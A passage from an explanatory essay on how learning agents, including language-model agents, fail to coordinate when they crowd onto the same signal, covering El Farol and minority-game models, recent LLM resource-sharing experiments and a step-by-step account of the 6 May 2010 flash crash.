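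Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the earlier paper's three authors, found that it had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplied a solution. Their set of strategies contains every strategy that an ordinary program could carry out, and the best responses to beliefs about the whole set. Bayesian players with suitable beliefs come close to an equilibrium in any repeated game whose rules they know. If they don't know the rules, they may never try an action they wrongly think is dangerous. For this case, Wyeth and colleagues use players who draw one hypothesis at random from their beliefs, act on it for a while, and then draw again.

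This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, whose proof requires payoffs that can vary by arbitrary amounts. In the newer construction, the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

It is hard to see how real agents could use this solution. A program can approximate some reflective oracles more and more closely, but it can't tell how close it has come. All the players must also consult the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They suggest the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. Copies of one AI model might also come close to sharing an oracle, though even copies can give different answers.

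Two recent papers on AI agents assume the grain of truth without showing how agents would acquire it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents that model themselves as part of the world can come to predict one another consistently, and call the assumption behind this very powerful. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) makes the same assumption about language models to prove that they can reach an equilibrium without further training. It also excludes one class of games in which learning and best-responding remain incompatible. These proofs show that mutual prediction is possible in principle, but not that separately trained agents would achieve it.

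### When learning never settles

Agents that make no attempt to model each other can also become unpredictable. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players, Alice and Bob, who had 50 possible moves each. Random numbers set the payoffs, which then stayed fixed. Each player kept a score *Q* for every move *i* and updated it by the rule

*Qᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *α*)*Qᵢ*(*t*) + the payoff that move *i* would have earned on average at time *t*.

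The player then chose each move with a probability proportional to exp(*βQᵢ*), so moves with better records became more likely.

The number *α* sets how fast the players forget. If *α* is 0.01, a payoff from 100 rounds ago keeps 37 per cent of its original weight, and if *α* is 0.1, it keeps almost none. The number *β* sets how strongly the players favour moves with high scores. A third number, Γ, is the correlation between Alice's payoffs and Bob's, and runs from −1 in a zero-sum game to 0 when their payoffs are unrelated.

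When the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short, both players settled on fixed strategies. With longer memories and less opposed interests, their strategies often cycled or became chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until histories that started out nearly identical look nothing alike. Some moves had a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then suddenly became common. Payoffs went through calm spells and bursts of rapid change, as prices do in financial markets.

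An observer can often forecast mild chaos by finding a past moment that resembles the present and checking what happened next. In the most complicated cases, the strategies varied in so many independent ways that no realistic amount of data would contain a close enough match. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable, meaning that any learning method would lead to this kind of chaos, but they tested only one learning rule. Experiments suggest that people learn roughly as that rule describes, but most of those experiments used games with few moves.

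Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to *p* players. When payoffs are uncorrelated and the number of possible moves is very large, the players settle on a single stable outcome only if

*α*/*β* > √[*e*(*p* − 1)],

where *e* ≈ 2.718. More players must therefore forget faster if they are to settle. The table applies this condition with *β* = 0.01, a value that Galla and Farmer used.

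| Number of players | Smallest *α*/*β* at which they settle | Rounds in which a past payoff must lose half its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 42 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 21 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 14 |
| 50 | 11.54 | 6 |

Two players in a zero-sum game settle if they forget at all, but with three or more players, some forgetting isn't always enough. When the players' interests partly agree, Sanders and colleagues find several stable outcomes instead of chaos, and the starting point determines which one the players reach.

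These results are some of the best support for the moving-world hypothesis. A longer memory and a sharper preference for what has worked, which would normally count as improvements in a learner, both reduce *α*/*β* and so push the group towards instability, and adding peers makes this worse.

However, the formula assumes random payoffs that depend on exactly what every other player does. In many real settings an agent cares mainly about the total of its peers' actions, which the model doesn't cover. The evidence from simulations is also limited. A game with ten players and ten moves each would need 100 billion random payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues could simulate at most five players, with four moves each. The formula fitted those results less well than the results for two players. Chaos in itself also doesn't show that the players earn less than they would at an equilibrium.

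### Patterns that disappear when agents use them

Galla and Farmer's players respond to whatever has brought high payoffs, including patterns that exist only because of the other player's current behavior. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that AI agents will destroy such patterns by exploiting them. In their example, restaurant-booking agents make phantom reservations to secure seats for their users, the restaurants' own agents respond by overbooking, and pricing programs count all these bookings as real demand. Restaurants across the city end up fully booked but with empty tables, even though each program does its job.

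Their term for the underlying problem is endogenous non-stationarity. An agent faces it if its own policy *π*, once in use, changes how its surroundings behave or what they reward, because other agents respond to it. In symbols,

*P*_π(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) ≠ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*),

so the chance that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s*′ is no longer what it was in the historical data. (Changes with an outside cause, such as the seasons, don't count.) The "train-test-deploy gap" is how much worse the agent then does:

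Gap(*π*) = *J*_train(*π*) − *J*_deploy(*π*),

where *J*_train is its expected performance on past data and *J*_deploy is its expected performance among agents who react.

The gap between agents' scores on past data and in use can widen even as the agents become more competent. Suppose a weak agent scores 50 on past data and 45 in use, while a strong one scores 100 and 60. The gap grows from 5 to 40, but the strong agent still does better in use, which is what matters.

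An obvious reply is that a sufficiently capable agent would learn to predict the reactions as well. Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this:

- **Novelty.** Past data can't show how others will behave once a new and powerful system is operating among them at scale.
- **Reflexivity.** Others may respond to the prediction itself, as Scriven's chooser does.
- **Combinatorial explosion.** The number of possible joint behaviours grows too fast to model, which is a version of the simulation budget.

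None of these problems makes prediction impossible in every case. A developer can release a system to a few users and watch how others respond, although responses at full scale may differ. An agent can avoid the combinatorial explosion when it needs to know only a total.

Trivedi and colleagues go further and claim that the problem gets worse with capability, because a more capable agent exploits patterns more deeply and so gives others stronger reasons to adapt. Their formal appendix doesn't establish this. It defines a policy as self-undermining if adjusting it to do better on past data makes it do worse in use, and splits the effect of such an adjustment into two parts:

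total effect = direct effect + effect of the others' responses.

The appendix assumes that the direct effect is positive, that the other agents best-respond, and that their responses hurt the agent. It concludes that the total effect is negative if the responses are large enough. For example, if an adjustment directly raises the agent's payoff by 3, the agent ends up 2 better off when the responses lower it by 1, but 2 worse off when they lower it by 5.

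The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't include capability, so the claim that the effect grows with capability is an assumption. The proposition assumes that responses are large and harmful, and it gives no reason to expect them to become larger as agents improve. More capable agents might provoke stronger responses, but they might also foresee those responses and hold back, or find gains that nobody has any reason to resist, as when a delivery firm discovers a shorter route.

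Trivedi and colleagues collect mixed evidence. Search engines and the people who try to manipulate their rankings have been adapting to each other for decades, which fits the claim well. But Trivedi and colleagues' appendix also cites research finding that price differences between cryptocurrency exchanges often lasted for days, although traders could have profited by removing them. They also point out that decades of better modelling have not made financial markets reliably predictable over long periods, but this, like the example of the racing drivers, is poor evidence about accidents.

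### Learning without forecasts

An agent can also do reasonably well without predicting its peers. No-regret methods guarantee that its average regret shrinks towards zero, whatever the others do. In one of the best known, Galla and Farmer's rule with *α* = 0, the agent never forgets. It keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and favours the actions with the highest totals.

Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the agent has *K* actions and plays *T* rounds. With a suitable choice of *β*, its expected regret is at most

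√[(*T*/2) ln *K*].

For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the limit on regret is √(5,000 × 2.303) ≈ 107, or about 1 per cent of the highest possible payoff per round. Over a million rounds, that share falls to 0.1 per cent. The number of actions matters little, since 1,000 actions over 10,000 rounds would raise the limit only to 186. The guarantee requires neither a grain of truth nor knowledge of the other agents' payoffs. It holds even if their moves are chaotic, so an agent can have low regret in a group whose behaviour nobody can forecast.

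This supports the steady-world hypothesis, but regret is calculated with the others' past moves held fixed, so it leaves out how they would have reacted if the agent had behaved differently.

A grim trigger shows how much this can matter. Take the Prisoners' Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (2 each for cooperating, −1 each if both are aggressive, 3 for a lone aggressor). The opponent cooperates until the agent is aggressive, and is aggressive for ever after. Over 10,000 rounds:

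| The agent's behaviour | What it earns | Its regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always aggressive | −9,996 | 0 |
| Always cooperative | 20,000 | 10,000 |

The aggressive agent lost almost 10,000 but has no regret, because once its opponent had turned aggressive, cooperating would have lost it even more. The cooperative agent earned 20,000 but has a large regret, because aggression would have earned 3 a round against an opponent who went on cooperating. By this measure it made a mistake in every round, even though its opponent would have stopped cooperating after one round of aggression.

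Low regret is also a weak guarantee against accidents. A regret limit of 107 over 10,000 rounds would allow about 107 rounds in which the agent earned nothing when it could have earned the maximum. A disaster produced by the agents' joint behaviour adds nothing to any agent's regret if no single agent could have escaped it by acting differently in that round.

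## Crowding when many agents read the same signal

Crowding occurs when many agents make the same move at the same time because they reason alike from the same signal. It can cause a bad joint outcome even if no agent is trying to outwit the others. Better data may not prevent crowding, since a forecast can be accurate until everyone acts on it.

### A bar with room for sixty

The best-known example comes from El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go. They don't consult one another, and they know only how many came in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 people come, so anyone who expects fewer than 60 goes and everyone else stays home.

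Suppose they all trust the same forecast. If it is 35, all 100 go, and if it is 80, nobody does, so the forecast is wrong either way. They make it wrong by acting on it, even though they would all like it to be accurate, unlike Scriven's chooser, who wants to prove the forecaster wrong.

Arthur then simulated agents that forecast attendance in different ways. If attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, one rule predicts last week's figure (35), another the figure from two weeks ago (22), another the figure from five weeks ago (76), and another the mirror image of last week's figure around 50 (65). Each agent received a random handful of such rules and followed whichever had been most accurate so far.

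Average attendance always settled at 60. At any time, about 40 per cent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 and the rest forecast fewer, although the rules in use kept changing. Arthur's explanation is that this split corrects itself. If 70 per cent of the rules forecast a crowd for a while, only 30 people would come, which would improve the record of rules that forecast about 30, and the agents holding those rules would start going. Regular cycles disappeared because agents whose rules detected them acted on them. Arthur doubted that cleverer forecasting rules would change any of this.

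The result depends on the agents having different rules. If they all had the same set, they would all follow the same most accurate rule and so share one forecast. Even with different rules, attendance can average 60 but be far from it on many evenings, so the size of the swings matters too.

### Counting strategies in the minority game

In 1997, Challet and Zhang's *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* simplified the bar problem into the minority game. In each round, an odd number *N* of agents choose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side win. The agents know only which side won each of the last *m* rounds. A strategy lists a move for every possible history of those *m* rounds. With *m* = 2 there are four histories, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies. With *m* = 8 there are about 10⁷⁷ strategies. Each agent draws a few strategies at random before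 the first round, then in each round plays the one that would have won most often so far.

Many of these strategies are nearly the same. Hart and Johnson, in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, therefore use a smaller set in which any two strategies are either exact opposites or agree on half of the histories. With *m* = 2, for example, AAAA and BBBB are opposites, while AAAA and AABB agree half the time. Eight such strategies are enough to reproduce the main features of the game with all sixteen. In general the number is 2ᵐ⁺¹, so the number of distinct strategies per agent is

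*η* = 2ᵐ⁺¹ / *N*.

When *η* is well below 1, many agents share a strategy. Those who rank it best among the few they hold form a crowd and move together. Other agents, who drew worse strategies, play the opposite one, and their moves cancel part of the crowd's. This cancelling is weak when there are few strategies, because nearly every agent then holds a good one. It gets stronger as *m* grows and more agents hold only poor ones. When *η* is very large, hardly any two agents share a strategy or play opposite ones, and the total behaves as if every agent were flipping a coin.

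Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, give formulas for the typical swing *σ*, which is the standard deviation of the difference between the two sides. Let *D* = 2ᵐ⁺¹ be the number of strategies. If *η* < 1 and each agent has two strategies, the lower bound is

*σ* = *N* × √(1 − 1/*D*²) / √(3*D*),

and the upper bound is √2 times as large. If *η* > 1,

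*σ* ≈ √[*N*(1 − *N*/*D*)].

For 101 agents with *m* = 2, *D* is 8, and the lower bound is 101 × 0.992 / 4.90 ≈ 20.5. With *m* = 8, *D* is 512, and the swing is √(101 × 0.803) ≈ 9.0. Agents who flipped coins would produce a swing of √101 ≈ 10.

| Memory *m* | Distinct strategies | *η* | Typical swing, 101 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.08 | 20.5 to 28.9 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.16 | 14.5 to 20.6 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.32 | 10.3 to 14.6 |
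| 8 | 512 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 20.3 | 9.8 |

(The table leaves out memories of 5 to 7 because the formulas are unreliable near *η* = 1, where the second one gives a swing of zero. The number of agents on one side varies by half as much as the difference between the sides.)

Adding more agents of the same kind doesn't help. With 1,001 agents and *m* = 2, the swing is about 200 to 290, still 20 to 29 per cent of the crowd, while coin-flippers would produce a swing of only 32. In the terms used earlier for totals, the swing of 101 agents with *m* = 2 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.03 to 0.07 between any two agents.

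### Why a longer memory calms the crowd

Agents with longer memories can produce a steadier total in the minority game, as Challet and Zhang saw in simulations of 1,001 players. When they mixed players with different memories, those who remembered more also won more often, up to a memory of about six rounds. Both findings seem to support the steady-world hypothesis.

However, the agents were not learning anything useful from the past. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna replaced the true history with a random string, which was redrawn each round and shown to all the agents. The swings stayed the same size. A longer string makes the swings smaller because it allows more distinct strategies, so fewer agents play the same one. When Cavagna gave each agent a different random string, the total varied as much as if the agents were flipping coins. *Relevance of memory in Minority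 Games* later found that using the true history makes a measurable difference, but that the game with a random history is qualitatively similar.

Other apparent improvements made the group worse. When Challet and Zhang gave each player more strategies, average performance tended to fall because players switched too often to whichever strategy had just done well. They also tried repeatedly replacing the worst player with a copy of the best one. The swings shrank over time when one of each copy's strategies was changed at random, but exact copies filled the population with clones and caused enormous waste. Firms that all switch to the highest-scoring AI model may be making the same kind of exact copies.

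Speed can also reduce variety. Johnson and colleagues argue that a trading program that must act within a fraction of a second has to be simple and can use little past information, so *m* is small and *η* falls below 1. They offer this to explain thousands of price jumps too brief for people to react to. The argument applies to agents that gain speed by giving up sophistication, not to agents that gain both at once, as AI models may when hardware improves.

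### Language models with a shared resource

A language model can reason about the other players, which the agents in the minority game cannot. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested whether this helps. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, groups of three or four agents shared a resource, such as electricity or computing power, that could meet one or two requests per round. Each agent decided in each round whether to request one unit. Agents driven by language models received the size of the group, the capacity and the demand in the last five to ten rounds. An agent won a point if it made a request and the resource could meet all the requests, or if it held back and the others overloaded the resource. Otherwise it lost a point.

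Mori and Johnson compared the models with agents who make requests at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. Average demand then equals capacity. For four agents and two units, that probability is one half, so each round is like four coin flips with 16 equally likely results. In four of them exactly three agents make a request, and in one all four do. The chance of overload is therefore

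(4 + 1) / 16 = 31.25%.

For three agents and one unit, the same method gives 7/27, or 25.9%.

The language models did much worse. In groups of four with two units of the resource, smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models find more patterns in short histories, draw the same conclusions and so act together.

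The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence for this because the runs also differed in the agents' personality prompts and in how the experimenters added randomness. Mori and Johnson also report no confidence intervals, and two of their figures cannot describe the same runs. An overload in a group of four takes at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% means that the average agent contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But in the analysis of individual behaviour, 19 of the 20 large-model agents from groups of four are in a cluster whose average was 21%. With those 19 agents, the cluster's average would have been higher than 21% even if its other agents had contributed to no overloads.

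The random baseline also isn't what a skilled player would aim for, because the scoring rewards agents for staying out of an overload. Suppose each of the four agents makes a request with probability *p*. An agent that makes a request wins if at most one of the other three does so too, and an agent that holds back wins only if all three make requests. These chances are equal when

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*³,

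which gives *p* ≈ 0.65. This is an equilibrium, and agents who play it overload the resource in 57% of rounds. (In another equilibrium the same three agents overload it every time, since none of them would gain by holding back alone.) The smaller models' 53.8% is therefore close to what self-interested players might produce, and only the larger models' result needs a further explanation. Mori and Johnson make a related point about three agents and one unit, where the probability that wins the group the most points overloads the resource half the time.

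Personality prompts had a large effect. With three agents and one unit, groups of large models told to be cautious caused overloads in 25% of rounds. The rate was 70% for agents told to be contrarian, 81% for those told to follow trends, and 89% for those told to be optimistic. The optimists caused overloads by making too many requests, not by surging and retreating together, since their moves were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Three independent agents who each made a request 79% of the time would have caused overloads just as often. This is still crowding of a sort, because the same instruction gave all three the same bias, but a designer could correct a constant bias more easily than a sudden collective swing.

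These results don't show how dozens of current models would behave, because most of the models were already old when the paper appeared and each group had only three or four agents. The agents also didn't know that the others were language models, so they had no reason to consider what a copy of themselves would do.

### Seven small models and a crossover

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used much weaker language models but could control their behaviour more closely. There were seven agents, built from six models with between 124 and 410 million parameters, the kind that might run on a cheap device without an internet connection. Each model received the recent demand figures as a string of digits and predicted the next digit. A separate program turned this prediction into a probability *f* that demand would stay within capacity. The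 agent then tried to use the resource with probability

*d* × *f* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *f*),

where *d* is the agent's disposition. An agent with *d* = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with *d* = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Do dispositions adapt? | Do agents form groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
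| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

When the resource had room for fewer than half of the agents, level 1 caused the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. With more room, levels 4 and 5 did best and overloads nearly disappeared. The curves crossed where capacity was about half the population, and they also crossed there in tests of levels 4 and 5 with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps or harms.

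Grouping had opposite effects on the two sides of the crossover. At level 5 the agents usually split into two opposed groups of three, with one agent in neither, which limits how many can surge together. With 15 agents, grouping reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40 per cent of the agents, and increased them by 8.9 points when there was room for 67 per cent.

But the designer of the level-1 agents had to know both the capacity and the population. Johnson's methods section defines these agents as trying independently, each with a probability equal to capacity divided by population. The language models at levels 3 to 5 knew neither number, and the agents at levels 4 and 5 had to adapt by trial and error. Under scarcity, then, the result mainly compares central tuning with adaptation, and is weaker evidence about whether intelligence is harmful.

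A simple probability calculation gives a similar crossover without any language models. The table shows how often seven agents that each decide independently at random whether to try the resource would overload it, both when their probability of trying is tuned to capacity and when it is fixed at one half.

| Capacity | Tuned to capacity | Always one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
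| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The columns cross between 3 and 4, around half of seven. Johnson's level-5 agents resembled the right-hand column in at least two respects. They overloaded a resource with capacity 1 in 91.5% of rounds, and when capacity was plentiful, only three or four of them tried to use it at a time on average, so their low overload rate there came partly from leaving capacity unused. Johnson instead attributes the crossover to whether the opposed groups fit within the capacity. Both explanations could be partly right.

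Johnson also reports that, at capacity 1, agents who followed their models' forecasts won in 84.2% of rounds even though the system was nearly always overloaded. Most of these wins came from holding back. An agent that uses the resource wins only if there is no overload, which was true in 8.5% of rounds, so the agents must have won by holding back in at least 75.7% of rounds. They predicted overload well but seldom obtained the resource.

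Johnson suggests that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars identical cheap software. On this evidence, the city could just as reasonably give sophisticated cars those two numbers and a random-number generator.

### When copies can tell themselves apart

Nobody appears to have repeated Mori and Johnson's game with the strongest models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from games in which two copies of a model do well only if they choose differently. If both copies choose from *K* options with the same probabilities, and independently, the chance that they differ is at most

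1 − 1/*K*.

With two options, that is one half. To do better, the copies need something that distinguishes them.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing a single round against copies of themselves, without communication. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for an equilibrium. In games that rewarded different choices, several smaller models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 because their copies kept making the same choice. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Copies choosing at random, independently and with the same probabilities, could not have come close to that, so Luna's copies must have used some difference between their positions, perhaps that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2. Gemini 3.5 Flash did even better across the two-player games overall.

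This is good evidence that more capable models can avoid crowding with one partner. But size alone didn't predict success among the smaller models. Sinishaw and colleagues left both leading models out of the team games, which had four to six players, because of the cost. In those games, most of the smaller models did worse than the equilibrium at sharing a congested resource. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5 with two actions to choose from, but slightly below zero with three.

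In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined why identical agents choose the same ball. Two agents had ten steps to collect eight balls, and a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. By the formula above, identical agents choosing at random would pick different balls at most 87.5% of the time with eight balls left, and at most half the time with two left. With no randomness in the models' output, the agents never finished. Calling one agent Leader and the other Follower made no difference, since neither label indicated which ball to take.

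Asking each agent to predict the other helped them separate, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the agents had to split up, compared with over 90% when they had to choose the same target. The agents did better when each one derived a division of labour from the scene and took the share that fitted its role. Agents using this method succeeded 99.6% of the time across the whole benchmark, compared with 71.1% for agents that had the same information but relied on predicting one another. Agents that are copies of one another may therefore benefit more from a shared convention than from better predictions.

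Giving agents more information about one another can make the group do worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small Qwen 2.5 model play a version of the El Farol bar game with room for seven. They varied how many of the others' past moves the agents could see, from none to all. The group tended to do worse as the agents saw more. In games where the agents gained by agreeing, seeing more helped or made little difference. Ilami and Heydari had adjusted the bar game so that attendance would fluctuate, and they tested only one model, so the effect may not be the same size elsewhere.

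Some groups of language models share a resource fairly well. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents could talk to one another, and according to Mori and Johnson's summary, attendance fluctuated slightly above the limit. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), simulated travellers chose between two roads for 20 days, until both roads took equally long. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents sharing a network tended to cooperate instead of settling into a selfish equilibrium, as long as the prompt covered several rounds and did not present the game as zero-sum. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites similar results for people, from experiments in which the number entering a market settled near its capacity, although individual choices stayed hard to predict.

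### When more ability makes the crowd worse

Making agents more capable is likely to worsen their joint result when it leads them to respond more alike to a signal they all see. If a company sold the people of Santa Fe a forecasting program better than any of their own rules, the first few buyers would benefit. Once 60 people owned and trusted it, the bar would be too full whenever the program recommended going, even though each purchase had made sense at the time.

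In Arthur's model this problem would correct itself, because the program's record would get worse and people would go back to other rules. That would take several bad evenings, which do little harm. If the shared resource were a power grid, the first overload might be a disaster that left the agents no chance to learn from it. Crowding among capable agents is therefore most dangerous in high-stakes situations they rarely get to practise.

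Extra ability can also reduce crowding, since it may let an agent notice that its peers are copies and use a random number, a role or a turn-taking rule to avoid them. GPT-5.6 Luna's results suggest that recent models can do something like this with one partner. But agents can only use such methods if they have some way to differ, and they will only want to if they gain by it. In Mori and Johnson's game they had little reason to, because anyone who stayed out of an overload profited from it.

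In the algebra of the two hypotheses, *k* is the rate at which peers become harder to deal with as everyone's ability grows. The minority game suggests that *k* could be low if the added ability brings more variety, but high if everyone adopts the same improvement. The second case is a serious possibility for AI agents, because a few companies supply most of the leading models and users tend to move to the best one. It is still unknown how the strongest models would behave in large groups without roles to separate them.

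## The flash crash of 6 May 2010, step by step

Stock markets offer some of the best evidence on crowding among fast programs, because exchanges record every trade. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down for the day fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. A flash crash is a very fast, large fall that no news explains and that often partly reverses soon after.

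### Futures, order books and market makers

An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index, so a trader can bet on the whole market or insure against its fall with one trade. The most important one on 6 May was the E-mini, which trades in Chicago. Each contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or about $55,000 that day. A fund called SPY tracks the same index and trades on the stock exchanges, so its price should move with the E-mini's.

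An order book is an exchange's list of unaccepted offers to buy or sell. Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell without moving the price far. Traders supply it by posting offers and waiting, and use it up by accepting other traders' offers. A market maker offers both to buy and to sell throughout the day, earns the small difference between the two prices, and tries to keep its holdings small. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade within milliseconds or less and seldom hold a position for long.

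### From the first sale to the five-second pause

The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash on 30 September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary, which gives the following sequence of events (times are Eastern).

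The day began with bad news about European government debt. By 2:30 pm, the offers to buy E-minis in the order book had shrunk to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. (The report does not name the company, but the press and later researchers identified it as Waddell & Reed.) The company set its program to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year it had made a sale at least as large, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that did consider price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the 75,000 sold on 6 May.

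High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers, and built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce that holding, so they were competing with the fund's program for buyers. The E-mini fell by about 3 per cent in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis and sold SPY or the shares in the index, which pushed share prices down as well.

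By 2:45:13 there were too few other buyers, and the high-frequency traders were rapidly passing contracts to one another, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. In the next 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent, to 1,056 index points. The remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts in total, less than 1 per cent of the morning's amount.

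At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the fall.

The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold roughly 40,000 in the next six minutes, at more than twice its earlier average rate. Yet the price rose quickly then, because buyers had returned. The size and speed of the sale therefore cannot explain the crash unless buyers had also disappeared.

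### How the sell program mistook volume for liquidity

Tying sales to volume is often sensible because a busy market can usually absorb more. Even a thin order book may not be a problem. *Reassessing Liquidity Beyond Order Book Depth*, from CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, explains that market makers often replace their offers faster when trading is heavy. But a program that tracks only volume cannot distinguish new buyers from traders passing the same contracts among themselves.

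The sell program could also raise the volume that it was measuring. Suppose other trading produces a steady volume *B* each minute, and every contract the program sells changes hands another *h* times within the minute. If *V* is the total volume in one minute, the total in the next is

*B* + 0.09 × (1 + *h*) × *V*.

Volume settles at about 2.2 times *B* if *h* is 5 and about 5.3 times *B* if *h* is 8, and the program's sales grow in proportion. If *h* is above about 10.1, both keep growing, even though nobody outside the loop is buying more than before.

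Nobody has published a figure for *h*, and it probably changed from second to second. But just before the pause, high-frequency traders were trading about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings. The regulators found that the sell program responded to rising volume by selling faster. A rule that slowed or stopped sales when the price fell sharply could have broken the loop.

### The crisis in individual shares

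While the E-mini was recovering, a second crisis developed in individual shares. Many firms that supplied liquidity there had systems that paused automatically when prices moved beyond set limits, so that staff could check why. The staff didn't know whether the prices were data errors, and some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Some firms returned with worse prices or smaller offers, and many withdrew completely. Dealers who normally filled many of small investors' orders themselves began sending most of them to the exchanges, where offers were already disappearing.

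Some orders to sell at any price then met only stub quotes. These are placeholder offers at absurd prices, such as one cent, which market makers used to satisfy a rule requiring them to always quote a price. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, give the example of Accenture, a consulting company whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. But over 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

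After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel all trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from those at 2:40. They cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. If a share was worth $40 at 2:40, a sale at $16 was cancelled, but a sale at $17 stood and the seller lost $23.

Traders did not know during the crash which trades would later be cancelled. Someone who bought at $10 and quickly resold at $30 might have the purchase cancelled but not the sale, and then owe shares that had gone back up to $40. Firms told the regulators that they weighed this risk, among other things, when deciding whether to go on trading. The prospect of cancellation therefore discouraged some of the buying that could have prevented the absurd prices.

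### What each program relied on

The table lists the information each kind of program had and the assumptions about other traders built into its design. These assumptions are inferred from the programs' behaviour because, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, researchers have no access to the code. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level.

| Program | What it could observe | What its design took for granted | Where this failed |
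|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's sell program | Volume over the previous minute | Heavy volume means many willing buyers | Much of the volume came from traders reselling to one another |
| High-frequency traders in E-minis | Trades and nearby offers, but not who made them | Somebody will soon take the contracts off their hands | The other fast traders were also trying to sell |
| Arbitrage programs | Prices in Chicago and New York | One market can absorb what the other cannot | Prices fell in both, too fast for arbitrageurs to keep up |
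| Systems supplying liquidity in shares | Price changes and the firm's own positions | A pause does no harm, because others will keep trading | Many firms paused at about the same time |
| Stop-loss orders | The latest price | A buyer will be waiting near that price | In some shares only stub quotes were left |

Most of these assumptions hold on an ordinary day. One firm can stop trading in a falling market with little effect on others, just as one person can go to the El Farol bar without crowding it. On 6 May, the share-dealing systems paused together because they reacted to the same price falls, which makes their pause a case of crowding.

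### Evidence from individual accounts

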